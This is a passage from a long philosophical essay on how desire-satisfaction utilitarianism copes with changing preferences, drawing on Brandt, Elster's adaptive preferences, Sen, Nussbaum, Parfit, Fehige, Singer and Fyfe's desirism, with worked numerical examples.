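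The happiness theory also handles regret simply. If the couple regret the wedding, their moments of regret are less happy and lower the total. If they never look back, the regret they would have felt makes no difference. The theory also gives a clear answer about the sceptic, which is that a utilitarian family would send for the priest if the visit would comfort him. Some people will dislike that answer, so at least one of Brandt's examples against the desire theory is also a problem for his own. The advantage of his theory is that it gives a reason for leaving out the past.

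### Harsanyi's appeal to present preferences

In his paper on substantive goods, Harsanyi claimed to avoid all these difficulties by using only a person's present preferences. He pointed out that people have a general feeling of satisfaction or dissatisfaction with their life as a whole, which depends on how far their present and expected experiences and circumstances match what they now prefer. His own version replaces these actual preferences with informed ones, and the person's expectations with reasonable ones. Neither version uses past or future preferences, so he thought changes in preference couldn't cause trouble.

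This is close to a procedure that Brandt already discussed, in which the father adopts his son's priorities at the time of the decision. The father gives his son's future desires the same weight that the son gives them. Brandt thought this procedure would win more sympathy in practice than any other version of the desire theory. But he saw that a son who wanted to satisfy his desires over his whole life would need to know which dates to count, and his father couldn't learn the answer by consulting him.

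Harsanyi's reply gives a definite figure for how well off the son is at any one time, but not for his life as a whole. The lexicon satisfies his preferences better at 20 and the bicycle does at 22, so a planner will get different answers in different years. The planner could add up the son's satisfaction levels over the years, but would then be using his future preferences after all. Using informed preferences helps only if the son at 20, knowing that his enthusiasm will pass, takes this as a reason to prefer the bicycle. He may not, since plenty of people know that they will tire of a hobby and still want to spend money on it now.

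Harsanyi also reported that Brandt had "convincingly argued" that the happiness theory is equivalent to a version of the actual-preference theory. Brandt did raise the idea, but as an objection that a desire theorist might make to him, that if pleasure is a matter of wanting an experience to continue, the happiness theory is just another desire theory and needs to show why it is better than the rest. Brandt asks whether it is a form of desire theory and answers "Strictly not". His reason is that an experience has utility because the person wants it to continue, not because the person wants the experience itself.

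Brandt admits that this is a fine point and that little should rest on it. He puts more weight on a larger difference, that his theory gives utility only to moments of experience. Harsanyi should have welcomed that difference, since earlier in the same paper he objected to happiness theories because people want real success, love and respect, not merely the belief that they have them. If the happiness theory were equivalent to a theory of actual preferences, that objection would apply to both.

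### Desires that include a date

R. M. Hare introduced terms that help with part of Brandt's problem. A now-for-now preference is about the time at which the person has it, while a now-for-then preference is about some other time. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare held that a prudent person would give priority to satisfying the now-for-now preferences that people have at each time.

Brandt allowed that a desire can be for something to happen at a particular time, but his example makes little use of this. A boy of 10 who longs for a bicycle normally wants it now, so that he can ride it with his friends, and getting one at 20 would not satisfy that desire. If all the son's desires are of this kind, neither present can satisfy any desire he had before 20. Neither could then produce the total counted from age 6, and the right figures are 300 and 74.

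The birthday present is therefore no reason to worry about the past, but in other cases a person really does want something for another time. The six-year-old wants a ride at 50, and the sceptic wants no priest at his deathbed. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether utilitarians should give such past preferences the same weight as present ones of equal strength.

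He sees a problem with either answer. Suppose that Tom doesn't mind whether he sells the house he inherited from his parents. His sister once strongly opposed selling it, but she recently changed her mind and would now like him to sell, though this desire is weaker than her old one. If only the strength of desires counts, Tom should keep the house, and his sister will be frustrated because of a desire she no longer has. Rønnow-Rasmussen also imagines a choice between a world of living beings who have the experiences they want and an empty world arranged just as its dead inhabitants had wished. If their wishes had been strong enough, the empty world would be better according to the theory.

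A utilitarian could avoid this by counting a satisfaction only when the person experiences it and takes pleasure in it. Rønnow-Rasmussen suggests that Hare moved in this direction in a 1989 reply to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. But this restriction would also exclude present desires that people care about deeply, such as a father's wish that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever hears about it.

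Another option is to give past preferences less weight. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that if satisfying a preference is good in itself, satisfying it shouldn't become less valuable merely because the preference now competes with a newer one. This argument assumes that the value something has in itself can't depend on circumstances, which a utilitarian might deny. But the utilitarian would still have to say how much less a desire counts after a year, or after ten, and nothing about desire suggests how quickly its weight should fall.

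Parfit thought that many desires are implicitly conditional on their own persistence, which would reduce the number of awkward cases. Someone who wants to spend next Saturday at the beach usually wants this only if it still appeals to them on Saturday. If they change their mind, staying at home doesn't frustrate the earlier desire, because its condition wasn't met. Most six-year-olds probably want future roller-coaster rides on the same condition. The sceptic's desire is clearly different, because he expected to change his mind and wanted nobody to call a priest even if he did.

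### Wanting something while getting it

Heathwood answers Brandt by counting a desire as satisfied only if the person gets the thing while still wanting it. He imagines having always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week beforehand his tastes change and he wants easy listening. Under this rule, easy listening would be better for him. He also imagines that he will want pushpin, a children's game, for only one more day, and then poetry for the rest of his life. If he must have one of them permanently, poetry is better because he will get what he wants year after year.

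This rule gives the same result for the birthday present as adding up the son's desires from 20, and the bicycle wins by 300 to 74. It is a genuine desire theory because it doesn't depend on whether anybody knows or feels anything. It also explains why most past desires don't count, because by the time we could act on them, the person no longer wants the thing.

Dorsey rejects the rule for two reasons. He agrees with the philosopher Ben Bradley that it seems to ignore all of our many desires about the future. He also thinks it is arbitrary. Desire theorists already allow that someone can benefit from an event on the other side of the world without ever hearing of it, and Dorsey sees no reason why distance in time should matter if distance in space doesn't.

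The first complaint goes too far. If I want to climb Everest in two years and still want to when I reach the top, I get what I want while I want it. The rule excludes only desires that end before the desired event happens, because people either change their minds or die. This also partly answers the second complaint. A woman whose letter arrives in India is far from the event but still cares about it, while someone who lost interest last year lacks that connection even if the event happens nearby. Death is a harder case, because people who die with a desire haven't changed their minds about it.

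The rule leaves two of Brandt's problems in place. It tells us to call the priest, and Heathwood doesn't say whether a present desire about the past, such as the couple's regret over their wedding, can count as satisfied or frustrated while it is held. The arithmetic is also still artificial. Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* describes a theory that applies the usual sum, satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, to a single instant. To get the value of a life, we also have to account for how long each episode lasts. Most of the bicycle's 300 points then come from years in which the son owns a bicycle, would rather have it than not, and seldom thinks about it.

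Heathwood prefers a theory that avoids these difficulties by requiring belief. On this theory, a person is better off when they want something to be true and believe at the same time that it is. The theory counts present desires, whatever date they concern. As long as the man wants rock and roll at his party, believing he will get it is good for him. When his tastes change, believing he will get easy listening becomes good for him. The couple's regret counts against the wedding because they wish they had spent the money differently and know that they didn't.

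But Heathwood also argues that being pleased about something is just wanting it for its own sake and believing that one has it. He gives the example of getting a sugary breakfast cereal he had loved as a child and still wanted, then finding it far too sweet. On his account, he got no pleasure from it because he stopped wanting it at the first mouthful, so the desire and the belief never overlapped. If he is right, his favoured desire theory is the same as hedonism, and he is happy with this conclusion. For a desire utilitarian, it amounts to accepting Brandt's recommendation. It also gives up the desire theory's advantage over hedonism in the case of the experience machine, since a person in the machine believes that they are getting what they want.

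### Benefits that arrive before the event

Dorsey proposes instead that a person benefits from a satisfied desire at the time he has the desire. Suppose that in January 2010 someone wants to climb Everest in 2012, but during 2011 he comes to hate the idea. In 2012, circumstances force him to climb it anyway. It would be strange to say that the climb is good for him in 2012, when he can't stand it. On Dorsey's view, it was good for him in 2010 and at every other time when he wanted it.

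This means that later events can affect how well someone's life was going years earlier, and Bradley objected to that. He imagined Kate, a pianist who gives up most of September to practise and plays brilliantly at the end of the month. We would naturally say that she sacrificed some of her welfare in September for the concert, not that the concert made the weeks of practice good for her at the time. Dorsey answers that Kate still gave up evenings with her friends that she wanted, so she made a sacrifice in one respect. Whether September was worse for her overall depends on whether she wanted those evenings more than to play well. He adds that if we deny this because the practice didn't feel good, we are rejecting the desire theory and not just his view about timing.

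An odder consequence concerns a person who at 30 wants never to get Alzheimer's disease. Suppose they get it at either 50 or 79, and die at 80 in both cases. If the desire ends when the disease begins, a late onset frustrates it for 49 years and an early one for only 20, so in that respect it would be better to fall ill early. Dorsey replies that such a person would normally also want any illness to be short, and that an illness beginning at 50 would frustrate many other desires for longer. These other desires make the late onset better overall, but only by outweighing the longer frustration of the original desire, which most people would give no weight at all.

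Dorsey's view also gives weight to past desires. If he badly wanted yesterday to play the organ today, and today would slightly rather not, playing it would apparently add more to his life's total than refusing. He thinks a person can reasonably ignore this, because people care more about their future welfare than their past welfare, and that may be all that prudence requires. To show that the issue isn't specific to desire theories, he supposes that hedonism is true and time travel is possible. You could send a book of knock-knock jokes to yourself at 12, when you would have found it hilarious, or read it tomorrow and laugh a little. If it is reasonable to care more about the future, you can keep the book, and nobody would conclude from this that hedonism was false.

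This is a good answer to Brandt's complaint that a desire theorist can't explain why people ignore their past desires. But it explains how individuals choose for themselves, and a utilitarian needs a rule for choosing on everyone's behalf. If someone could send a painkiller back in time to a stranger who was in agony last year, an impartial planner would surely have to count that relief in full. By the same reasoning, a planner who accepts Dorsey's view ought to count the benefits of today's acts to people's past selves, so the cases of Tom's sister and the empty world are a problem again.

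As for the roller coaster, Dorsey agrees with Parfit that a child's desire of this kind is usually conditional. Even if it isn't, a father can't know what his son will want at 50, so it would probably be foolish to make plans. But if the father somehow knew that the boy's desire was strong and unconditional, and that he would be indifferent at 50, Dorsey thinks arranging the ride would make the boy better off. Few people who shared Brandt's reaction to the example will find this more plausible than Brandt's own view of it.

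### When the choice changes what the person wants

Brandt noticed a further complication. Giving someone morphine, for example, may change their later desires, so the father has to know what his son would want after receiving each present. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, concentrates on choices of this kind. A woman knows that if she marries, she will adopt exacting ideas about marriage and wish she were single. If she stays single, her standards will relax and she will wish she were married. The following numbers show how she would regard each life:

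| | Her attitude to being married | Her attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Whether she marries or not, she would prefer the life she doesn't have. If we use the preferences she will actually have, we can't advise her until we know whether she will marry. Bykvist doubts that full information would make the two sets of preferences agree. It would help if her desire to marry were conditional on her still wanting to be married afterwards. But she may want to marry because she holds marriage sacred, and people don't usually mean such an ideal to lapse when they stop believing in it.

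Bykvist's solution is to judge each life by how the person would feel about it while living it. Married life gets −2 and single life gets 6, so she should stay single. The 8 she would give marriage as a single woman doesn't count, because she wouldn't be living the married life. This is persuasive because if I would hate being a soldier, envying soldiers as a civilian wouldn't make army life good for me. But the method requires us to compare the attitudes of two versions of the same person, at least enough to know where liking ends and disliking begins.

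But it doesn't solve Brandt's problem, and Bykvist doesn't offer it as a solution. He assumes that a person's attitude to each possible life stays the same throughout that life. If the woman would be glad of her marriage for ten years and regret it for the next thirty, there is no single number to enter in the table until someone decides which years to count.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats that decision as one about how to divide influence among a person's past, present and future selves. He came to this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that being a parent might change what he valued. He proposes to regard himself as a collective of these selves, who have different values, rather than as a single person. The right choice is then the one that ranks highest on a weighted average of their values.

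Which birthday present is better depends heavily on the weights. If every year from 6 to 80 has the same weight, the bicycle wins by as large a ratio as it did in the first sum. If the son's present self has all the weight, the lexicon wins. Suppose we leave out the past and divide the weight between the son who loves Greek, who prefers the lexicon by 10, and the son after 21, who prefers the bicycle by 4. The lexicon then wins if the present self has more than two-sevenths of the weight, or about 29%. The son's desires don't determine whether it should have that much. Brandt's procedures therefore reappear as different ways of setting the weights, although the framework has the merit of allowing compromises between them.

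Treating a person as a collective of selves whose values we can weigh and average also fits uneasily with a theory that adds up the welfare of separate individuals. A utilitarian who accepts this view might as well add up the selves directly. The sum would then depend less on the boundaries between persons than on how long each set of desires lasts.

### Keeping to stable desires

At the end of his essay, Brandt describes a more modest course for the desire theorist, which is to apply the theory only when the relevant desires are roughly stable. If the son would always prefer the bicycle by about the same amount, it wouldn't matter which dates his father counted. A desire theorist might add that such cases are the most common and important ones, and that a person's present priorities are a reasonable guide in them. Brandt even allows that following present priorities would be a fair rule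 of thumb for maximising happiness.

This is a substantial concession, because many of the desires that matter most to people, such as the desire to be free of pain or to have friends, last for most of their lives. The concession makes the theory less useful for decisions whose effects last for decades, such as choosing a career, and for policies that change what people want.

Utilitarians face a further difficulty, because stable desires settle the matter only within one life. Suppose a planner has one bicycle to give away. A woman of 70 wants it with a strength of 10, and a man of 20 wants it with a strength of 5, measured in comparable units. Both will keep the same desire until they die at 80. If the planner counts desires at the time of the decision, the woman should get the bicycle, by 10 to 5. If the planner adds up desires over the remaining years, her total is 10 × 10 = 100 and his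 is 60 × 5 = 300, so the man should get it.

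## When policy changes what people want

Brandt's advice to rely on stable desires doesn't help when an act changes the desires we would use to judge it. A planner can increase total desire satisfaction either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what they already have. Suppose a town has a car park, and its residents want a park there instead, with a total strength of 500. Building the park changes the balance from −500 to 500. Persuading everybody to want the car park just as strongly has the same effect and may cost much less.

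### Sour grapes

"Sour Grapes", an essay by the social theorist Jon Elster published in Sen and Williams, begins with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A utilitarian who takes the fox's preferences as given sees no loss in keeping the grapes from him. But the fox has these preferences only because he can't get the grapes, so they are a poor justification for denying him them. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to what they can get.

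Some changes in preference that look like adaptation are learning. Elster, building on a remark of Sen's, discusses a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but would rather stay in the country, and who prefers the city after moving there. Going back to the farm would restore his old preference if he had only got used to the city, but not if he had learned what city life is like. Elster would give extra weight to the learned preference but not the habitual one, though he admits that reversibility is an imperfect test because some addictions are irreversible too.

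He also distinguished adaptation from deliberate character planning, which the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Adaptation is an unconscious response to the pain of wanting what one can't have, whereas a character planner notices the frustration and decides to change. Elster's example is a man in a less than perfect marriage. He may dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, which is typical of adaptation, or learn to appreciate his wife's good points, which is typical of planning. Both relieve his frustration, but planning leaves him better off because he gets more enjoyment from what he has.

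An observer usually can't see how a desire was formed, so Elster tentatively proposed a test. A person who prefers *x* to *y* given one set of options shouldn't prefer *y* to *x* given another. A fox who gives up on grapes may stop caring whether he gets raspberries or strawberries, but he shouldn't reverse his ranking of them. The test is hard to apply to the people Elster worried about most, since someone who has always been poor has had only one set of options. Elster also admitted that he had no definition of an autonomous desire and could only list some ways desires fail to be autonomous.

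His main argument against utilitarianism concerns the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that industry made people want more, and that their wants grew faster than their incomes. The following numbers, which fit Elster's assumptions, show how much total satisfaction each way of life would give:

| | Village life | Early industry | Widely shared prosperity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By villagers' desires | 10 | 7 | 6 |
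| By industrial workers' desires | 2 | 6 | 12 |

A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot say whether early industry was an improvement, because the villagers say no and the workers say yes. One who adds up strengths compares the villagers' 10 with the workers' 6 and concludes that people should have stayed in their villages. Elster found this unacceptable. He agreed with Friedrich Engels that the old life, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings", and thought freeing people from resignation could be worth some loss of satisfaction.

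One reply is that early industry led to widely shared prosperity, and 12 is more than 10. This may justify the Industrial Revolution, but it would not justify a similar change that stopped halfway. Elster also considered the reply that the workers' frustration came from false hopes rather than new desires. Research on American soldiers in the Second World War had found more discontent about promotion in the services where promotion was more common, perhaps because soldiers there expected too much. A utilitarian could discount frustration that rests on a mistake. Elster doubted that false hopes explained all of the workers' frustration but conceded that this left a gap in his argument.

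A utilitarian can also deny that autonomy matters apart from its effects on satisfaction. Elster's example gives no further argument against this view. But anyone who holds it has to accept his comparison with tranquillisers, since a drug that removed the workers' new ambitions with no drawbacks would then be as good as anything else that produced the same total satisfaction.

### People who have learned to want little

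Sen thought this problem made desire a dangerous guide to the welfare of the very poor. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he wrote that beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives may take pleasure in small mercies and suppress their suffering in order to survive. A planner can then satisfy their desires while giving them very little. Suppose a clinic could go to a village where 100 people have given up on medical care and each want a clinic with strength 2, or to a suburb where 100 people already have one nearby and each want another with strength 6. The desires total 200 in the village and 600 in the suburb, so a planner who adds them up would build the clinic in the suburb.

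Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were particularly deprived. This is striking evidence against relying on what people say about their health, but weaker evidence about desires, because a widow may want to be well and not realise how ill she is. In Elster's terms, she may have misjudged her situation rather than stopped caring about it.

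Martha Nussbaum gave fuller cases in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Vasanti, in Gujarat, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad but also part of a woman's lot. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less than men earned and with no chance of promotion, and she didn't protest because she thought that was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished women without a reliable supply of clean water felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions.

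Some of these cases are harder for a desire utilitarian than others. Vasanti presumably never stopped wanting the beatings to end. She no longer felt entitled to complain, but the theory counts her desire whether or not she complains. The women in Andhra Pradesh may have learned something from the programme, in which case their later desires are better informed. Jayamma's case is harder because she knew that men were paid more. If she really didn't mind, giving her facts would not change the sum. Sen and Williams mention an even harder case, a person under an oppressive regime who lacks the courage to desire freedom.

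Sen and Nussbaum concluded that welfare can't consist in satisfying desires alone, and looked instead at what people are able to do and be. Heathwood defends the use of actual desires by arguing that a bad desire causes frustrations later. That argument doesn't help much with people who want too little to be frustrated.

### When adaptation is sensible

Adapting our desires to what we can get isn't always bad. Nussbaum notes that children may want to fly like birds and are probably better off when they drop the idea. An ageing mountaineer who comes to prefer gentle walks has adapted too, and it would be perverse for a planner to keep giving weight to his former desire to reach summits. Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that people generally have reason to act on such preferences if they would endorse them on reflection.

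Under this condition the mountaineer's desire still counts, but Jayamma's may too. A woman who grew up believing that women deserve less could reflect carefully and still endorse her lower wage. We could add that her reflection must be free from that upbringing, but everyone reflects with values they learned somewhere.

Elizabeth Barnes raised a different difficulty in "Disability and Adaptive Preference", also from 2009. Many disabled people say that they are glad to be as they are. Those who dismiss this as adaptation must already assume that disability makes a life worse, because the fact that people have adjusted to a condition is no evidence that it is bad. Schwartz made a similar complaint about corrected preferences, that we need a view of what is good for people before we can identify the defects. Barnes's argument is persuasive, and it means that a planner can hardly discount all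 adaptive preferences without overriding people who understand their own lives better than the planner does.

In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), Uma Narayan warned against another mistake, which is to assume that people who accept a restriction have stopped wanting better options. She described women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who live in seclusion and veil themselves. They dislike some aspects of this but value the standing it brings, and they know they would lose a great deal by refusing. Their choice to veil shows only what they prefer among the options they have. A planner who considered just their behavior would think they had adapted, but might find otherwise by asking what they would want if they could refuse without losing anything.

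A desire utilitarian can reasonably treat adaptation as a warning about a desire rather than a reason to ignore it. Elster suggests that the fewer options people have had, the more likely it is that lack of choice has shaped their desires. If they are free to do otherwise, at least that explanation fails. So the planner might put a small clinic in the village and see whether the villagers' desire for one grows, and whether it stays strong if the clinic closes. If it does, the planner has learned that the villagers now strongly want a clinic. But if the planner can't afford to keep it open, the test has made the villagers worse off by the theory's own measure.

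### When each policy makes itself popular

Some policies create desires without depriving anyone of much. Suppose a country must decide whether shops should open on Sundays. People who live with closed shops come to enjoy a quiet day with their families, while people who live with open shops come to rely on them. The numbers give the total satisfaction under each policy, according to the desires that people have after living under one or the other:

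| | Shops closed | Shops open |
|---|---|---|
| People used to closed shops | 8 | 5 |
| People used to open shops | 3 | 6 |

The planner keeps the shops closed if they are closed now, by 8 to 5, and open if they are open now, by 6 to 3. If a government changed the policy by accident, people would soon approve of the change. Public approval after a reform is therefore weak evidence that the reform was right, since the opposite reform would also have won approval.

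The planner can't tell from the table which row to use. If the planner should use the desires people have at the time of the decision, whichever policy came first should stay. If the planner should judge each policy by the desires of the people living under it, as Bykvist judged married and single life, the comparison is between 8 and 6, and the shops should close. But this comparison requires a common unit for two populations that will never both exist, and doubling the numbers in the second row would reverse the result.

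Elster's test can reveal a problem, because the ranking reverses, but it can't show which row to discard. Trying both policies would help if people then settled on one for good. If people who have lived with both always end up preferring closed shops, for example, their preference looks like the result of learning and deserves more weight. If they simply come to prefer whichever policy they had last, we learn nothing from the trial. Elster also doubted that more experience is always better. He thought that people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would choose between town and country with more information but less character of their own.

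### When each policy makes people want the other

The opposite can happen too. Elster's example is a person who prefers London when living in Paris and Paris when living in London, and he called such preferences counteradaptive. Suppose people who have closed shops miss the convenience, while people who have open shops long for a day of rest:

| | Shops closed | Shops open |
|---|---|---|
| People used to closed shops | 4 | 7 |
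| People used to open shops | 9 | 6 |

A planner who uses present desires will now change the policy every time people get used to it. Each change has public support but doesn't satisfy people for long. If the planner instead judges each policy by the desires of people living under it, keeping the shops open wins by 6 to 4.

Whether constant change would be a mistake depends on how quickly desires adapt to policy. If they adapt at once, a country that switches every year alternates between 4 and 6. Its average is 5, so it would do better to leave the shops open. But if people take a year to adapt, those used to open shops get a year of closure at 9. By the time they are used to closure, the shops reopen and they get a year at 7. The average is 8, which is higher than under either permanent policy. To apply the rule, the planner would need to know how quickly people adapt and what each switch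 costs.

Constant change can ruin people if each step leaves them with less. Elster illustrates this with an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in which a person always wants more of whatever they have least of. They start with half a loaf of bread and one and a half bottles of wine, and gladly trade these for three-quarters of a loaf and half a bottle. Now they are short of wine, so they accept a quarter of a loaf and three-quarters of a bottle. Next they accept three-eighths of a loaf and a quarter of a bottle. They welcome every trade and will eventually have almost nothing. Elster thought that such people become both freer and better satisfied if they lose their craving for novelty. People who lose their resignation may become freer but less satisfied, which is why he found adaptive preferences the harder problem.

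### Desires made in order to be satisfied

Policy can create new desires as well as change the objects of existing ones. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that firms create many of the wants they satisfy, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. He thought nobody could defend production by pointing out that it meets a want it created. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their desires from others, except basic ones such as those for food and shelter. Novels are worth having even though nobody would want to read them if none existed.

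Hayek is right that a desire's social origin doesn't make it worthless. But his reply doesn't address a problem for utilitarians who add up satisfactions, which Derek Parfit presented in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning for the rest of your life with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire isn't painful unless it goes unmet for an hour, and you will always have plenty of the drug. The injections give no pleasure and do no harm.

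If the desire for the drug has a strength of 10 and you satisfy it every morning, it adds 3,650 to your balance each year, or 146,000 over forty years. Few people would take the offer. Counting only informed desires doesn't exclude this one, because the addict knows all about the drug. Nor does the desire frustrate any others. Heathwood's requirement of genuine attraction might exclude it, but we could imagine a drug that made the injection appealing, and it still wouldn't be obvious that taking it was a good way to improve one's life.

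Parfit's answer was to stop adding up separate desires and to ask which whole life, or large part of a life, the person would prefer. He called these preferences global. You would probably prefer your life without the drug, so becoming addicted makes it go worse, even if you satisfy your desire for the drug every morning. Parfit also used global preferences to compare fifty excellent years with an unlimited number of years that are barely worth living. The long life must eventually contain a larger sum of satisfactions, but someone can prefer the fifty years without making a mistake.

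This is an improvement, and it fits the earlier argument for assigning numbers to whole outcomes instead of single desires. But a drug or an upbringing could change global preferences as well. If the addict came to prefer the life of an addict, we would have to decide, as with the Sunday shops, whether to count the person's earlier or later preferences, this time about their whole life.

### Whether the good is the thing or the getting

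The drug case also raises the question of what exactly is good about satisfying a desire. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Jan Österberg debated this in a written dialogue about preference utilitarianism. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2018) illustrates their positions with Ronnie, who wants to dance. On the object view, which Rabinowicz defended, dancing itself is good for Ronnie because he wants to dance. On the combined view, which Österberg defended, what is good is the combination of Ronnie's desire to dance and his dancing.

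Van Weelden prefers the object view because it fits what Ronnie cares about, which is dancing. Ronnie probably has no desire for the combination of wanting to dance and dancing, so on the combined view his good lies in something he may not want. A defender of the combined view could say that Ronnie has a second desire, for his first one to be satisfied. But then explaining the value of satisfying the second desire would require a third, and so on without end.

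The choice between the combined view and the object view seems to matter when a policy creates desires. In an example from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, we paint the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that it were red. On the combined view, the world now contains one more good package of a desire and its satisfaction, which looks like a reason to hand out the pills. On the object view, a red tree is good for Kate only because she wants it, and nobody wanted one before she took the pill.

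However, the object view doesn't prevent the problem by itself. As Van Weelden accepts for the sake of argument, the two views may agree completely about how well off a person is. On both views, Kate's desire is satisfied after the pill and her welfare has risen by the same amount. To explain why we shouldn't give her the pill, a utilitarian has to add that we should judge the results by the desires people have apart from our choice. This works for Kate, who has no interest in the tree beforehand. But it also means we can't count the satisfaction that Hayek's readers get from novels they would never otherwise have wanted, unless they already wanted to acquire new interests.

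### Fehige and the avoidance of frustration

Fehige drew a more radical conclusion in "A Pareto Principle for Possible People" (1998). He argued that a satisfied desire is exactly as good as no desire, other things being equal, and called this antifrustrationism. In his words, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers." The social total then loses its first term:

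**W = −Σᵢ Fᵢ**

Kate's pill now achieves nothing, and neither do 146,000 points' worth of injections. We still have reason to satisfy people's existing desires, because they would otherwise be frustrated. The theory also explains why it seems wrong to create people who will suffer, but not wrong to refrain from creating happy people.

A drawback of Fehige's formula is that it gives a negative score even to a nearly perfect life. Suppose a woman would have satisfied desires with a total strength of 10,000 and a single frustrated desire with a strength of 1. Her life has a balance of 9,999 on the original formula but −1 on Fehige's, which implies that it would have been better in itself if she had never existed. An empty world scores 0, and no world can score higher. An antifrustrationist can reply that people who already exist want to go on living and to have children, so emptying the world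 would frustrate them. That is a reason not to empty it now, but an empty world would still have the best possible score if nobody existed to begin with.

Antifrustrationism also makes the problem of resignation worse. When a poor woman stops wanting medical care, her frustration disappears just as it would if she got it. On the original formula, treating her counts for more than persuading her not to want care, because a satisfied desire scores above zero. On Fehige's formula the two are equally good, so the planner can choose the cheaper one. Fehige's formula can therefore justify making people want less, whereas the original can justify making them want more because it gives satisfaction positive value.

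### Why Peter Singer changed his mind

Peter Singer once held a view close to Fehige's. He compared creating an unsatisfied desire to entering a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the desire merely cancels. But in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), he worried that this view implies a universe with no conscious beings is better than one full of very good lives, since even good lives contain some unsatisfied desires. Singer thought it much more plausible that the full universe is better, but he could see no way to reach that conclusion without some value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

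By the time Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek published *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he had become a hedonist, partly because his view of ethics had changed. He had followed Hare in treating moral judgements as prescriptions rather than truths, which made preferences the natural basis for ethics. He came to think that reason can discover moral truths, and that some desires are irrational even when they involve no factual error. Parfit had imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Monday. If such a preference is irrational, it is hard to see why satisfying it should be good in itself. Following Sidgwick, Singer and de Lazari-Radek argued that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves.

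Hedonism gives simple answers about created desires. Novels are worth having because people enjoy them, and Parfit's drug is worthless because nobody enjoys it. Happiness can outweigh the frustrations in a life, so hedonism avoids the conclusion that an empty universe is best. But a hedonist has to count resignation as a success if people are contented enough, and so has no stronger objection to it than a desire theorist does. Singer's move to hedonism also depends on accepting moral truths that are independent of desire, which many desire theorists reject.

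### Fyfe's theory

Alonzo Fyfe treats changing desires as the central subject of his theory, not as a difficulty for it. Some desires are malleable, meaning that praise, blame, reward and punishment can strengthen or weaken them. Fyfe holds that morality is mainly about using these methods well. In *Definition*, Fyfe (2016) describes a good desire as one that tends to fulfil other desires. A desire to help people in trouble passes this test, while a desire to take their property usually fails. The Desirism Wiki, which explains the theory under its later name, treats desires as tools whose value depends on what they bring about.

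Robert Adams had already judged motives by their usefulness in *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976). His example was an art lover who stays in the cathedral at Chartres longer than is best, but who would enjoy it far less if he kept calculating what was best. A motive can therefore be useful even if some of the acts it leads to are not. Adams assessed motives by the total utility they produced. Fyfe appears to do the same with desire fulfilment in place of utility, but he denies it.

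In *Desire Fulfillment Rule Utilitarianism* (2009), Fyfe compares two worlds. In World A, a creature wants something to be the case, and it is. In World B, the same thing is the case but there is no creature. A utilitarian who wants to maximise desire fulfilment would choose World A. Fyfe thinks neither world is more valuable, because what the creature wants is equally true in both. The creature has a reason to prefer World A only if it also wants something that is true there and not in World B, such as its own survival. On this account, each desire sets its own goal, and nobody needs the further goal of increasing fulfilment in general. This agrees with the object view, and it means Fyfe has no reason to give Kate her pill.

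But Fyfe still needs totals to decide which desires are good. In *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012), he says that people should promote the desires they generally have "many and strong reasons" to promote. Since desires are the only reasons on his theory, this means weighing the number and strength of the desires a given desire serves against those of the desires it thwarts. When a reader asked how anyone could calculate this, Fyfe answered that a rough estimate is enough, just as someone can glance at a few dozen bank accounts and guess the total. That answer makes sense only if there is a total to estimate. So Fyfe relies on sums to rank desires, even though no total is valuable in itself on his theory. Another reader, Luke, asked whether an ordinary preference utilitarian couldn't say exactly the same.

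The definition also looks circular, since we judge each desire by other desires that need judging too. Fyfe compares this to coherentism, the theory that beliefs justify one another by fitting together, and elsewhere calls it a feedback loop. Such circularity can be harmless, but it may allow more than one answer. For example, a majority may want to suppress a sect that wants to worship, so that each desire thwarts the other. If we assume that the desire to worship is good, the desire to suppress it is bad because it thwarts a good desire, and the desire to worship is then good because it thwarts a bad one. If we instead assume that the desire to suppress is good, the same reasoning makes the desire to worship bad, so the definition alone gives no reason to favour the sect.

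Fyfe can break the circle by giving every desire its actual strength before he judges any of them. Suppose 10,000 people want to suppress the sect, each with a strength of 3, and its 1,000 members want to worship, each with a strength of 20. Suppression thwarts desires with a total strength of 20,000, while worship thwarts desires with a total strength of 30,000, so on these figures the desire to worship is the worse one. Other desires might change the result, since most people have reason to fear a society in which majorities suppress minorities, but the sect's protection would then depend on those desires being numerous and strong.

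Fyfe could also say that we should discourage whichever desire is easier to change. This exposes the theory to an objection from *Desire Utilitarianism*, a forum debate that RyanCarey (2008) started. A participant called DanielLC pointed out that people are easier to change than the universe, and suggested keeping everyone in small, brightly lit cages until they came to love big, dark, empty spaces, of which the universe has plenty. Fyfe can answer that people now want very much not to live in cages, and that those desires count against the plan. But a thorough enough programme would change those desires too. To reject it, Fyfe has to judge it by what people want before it begins, which is the same choice of date that the Sunday shops example required.

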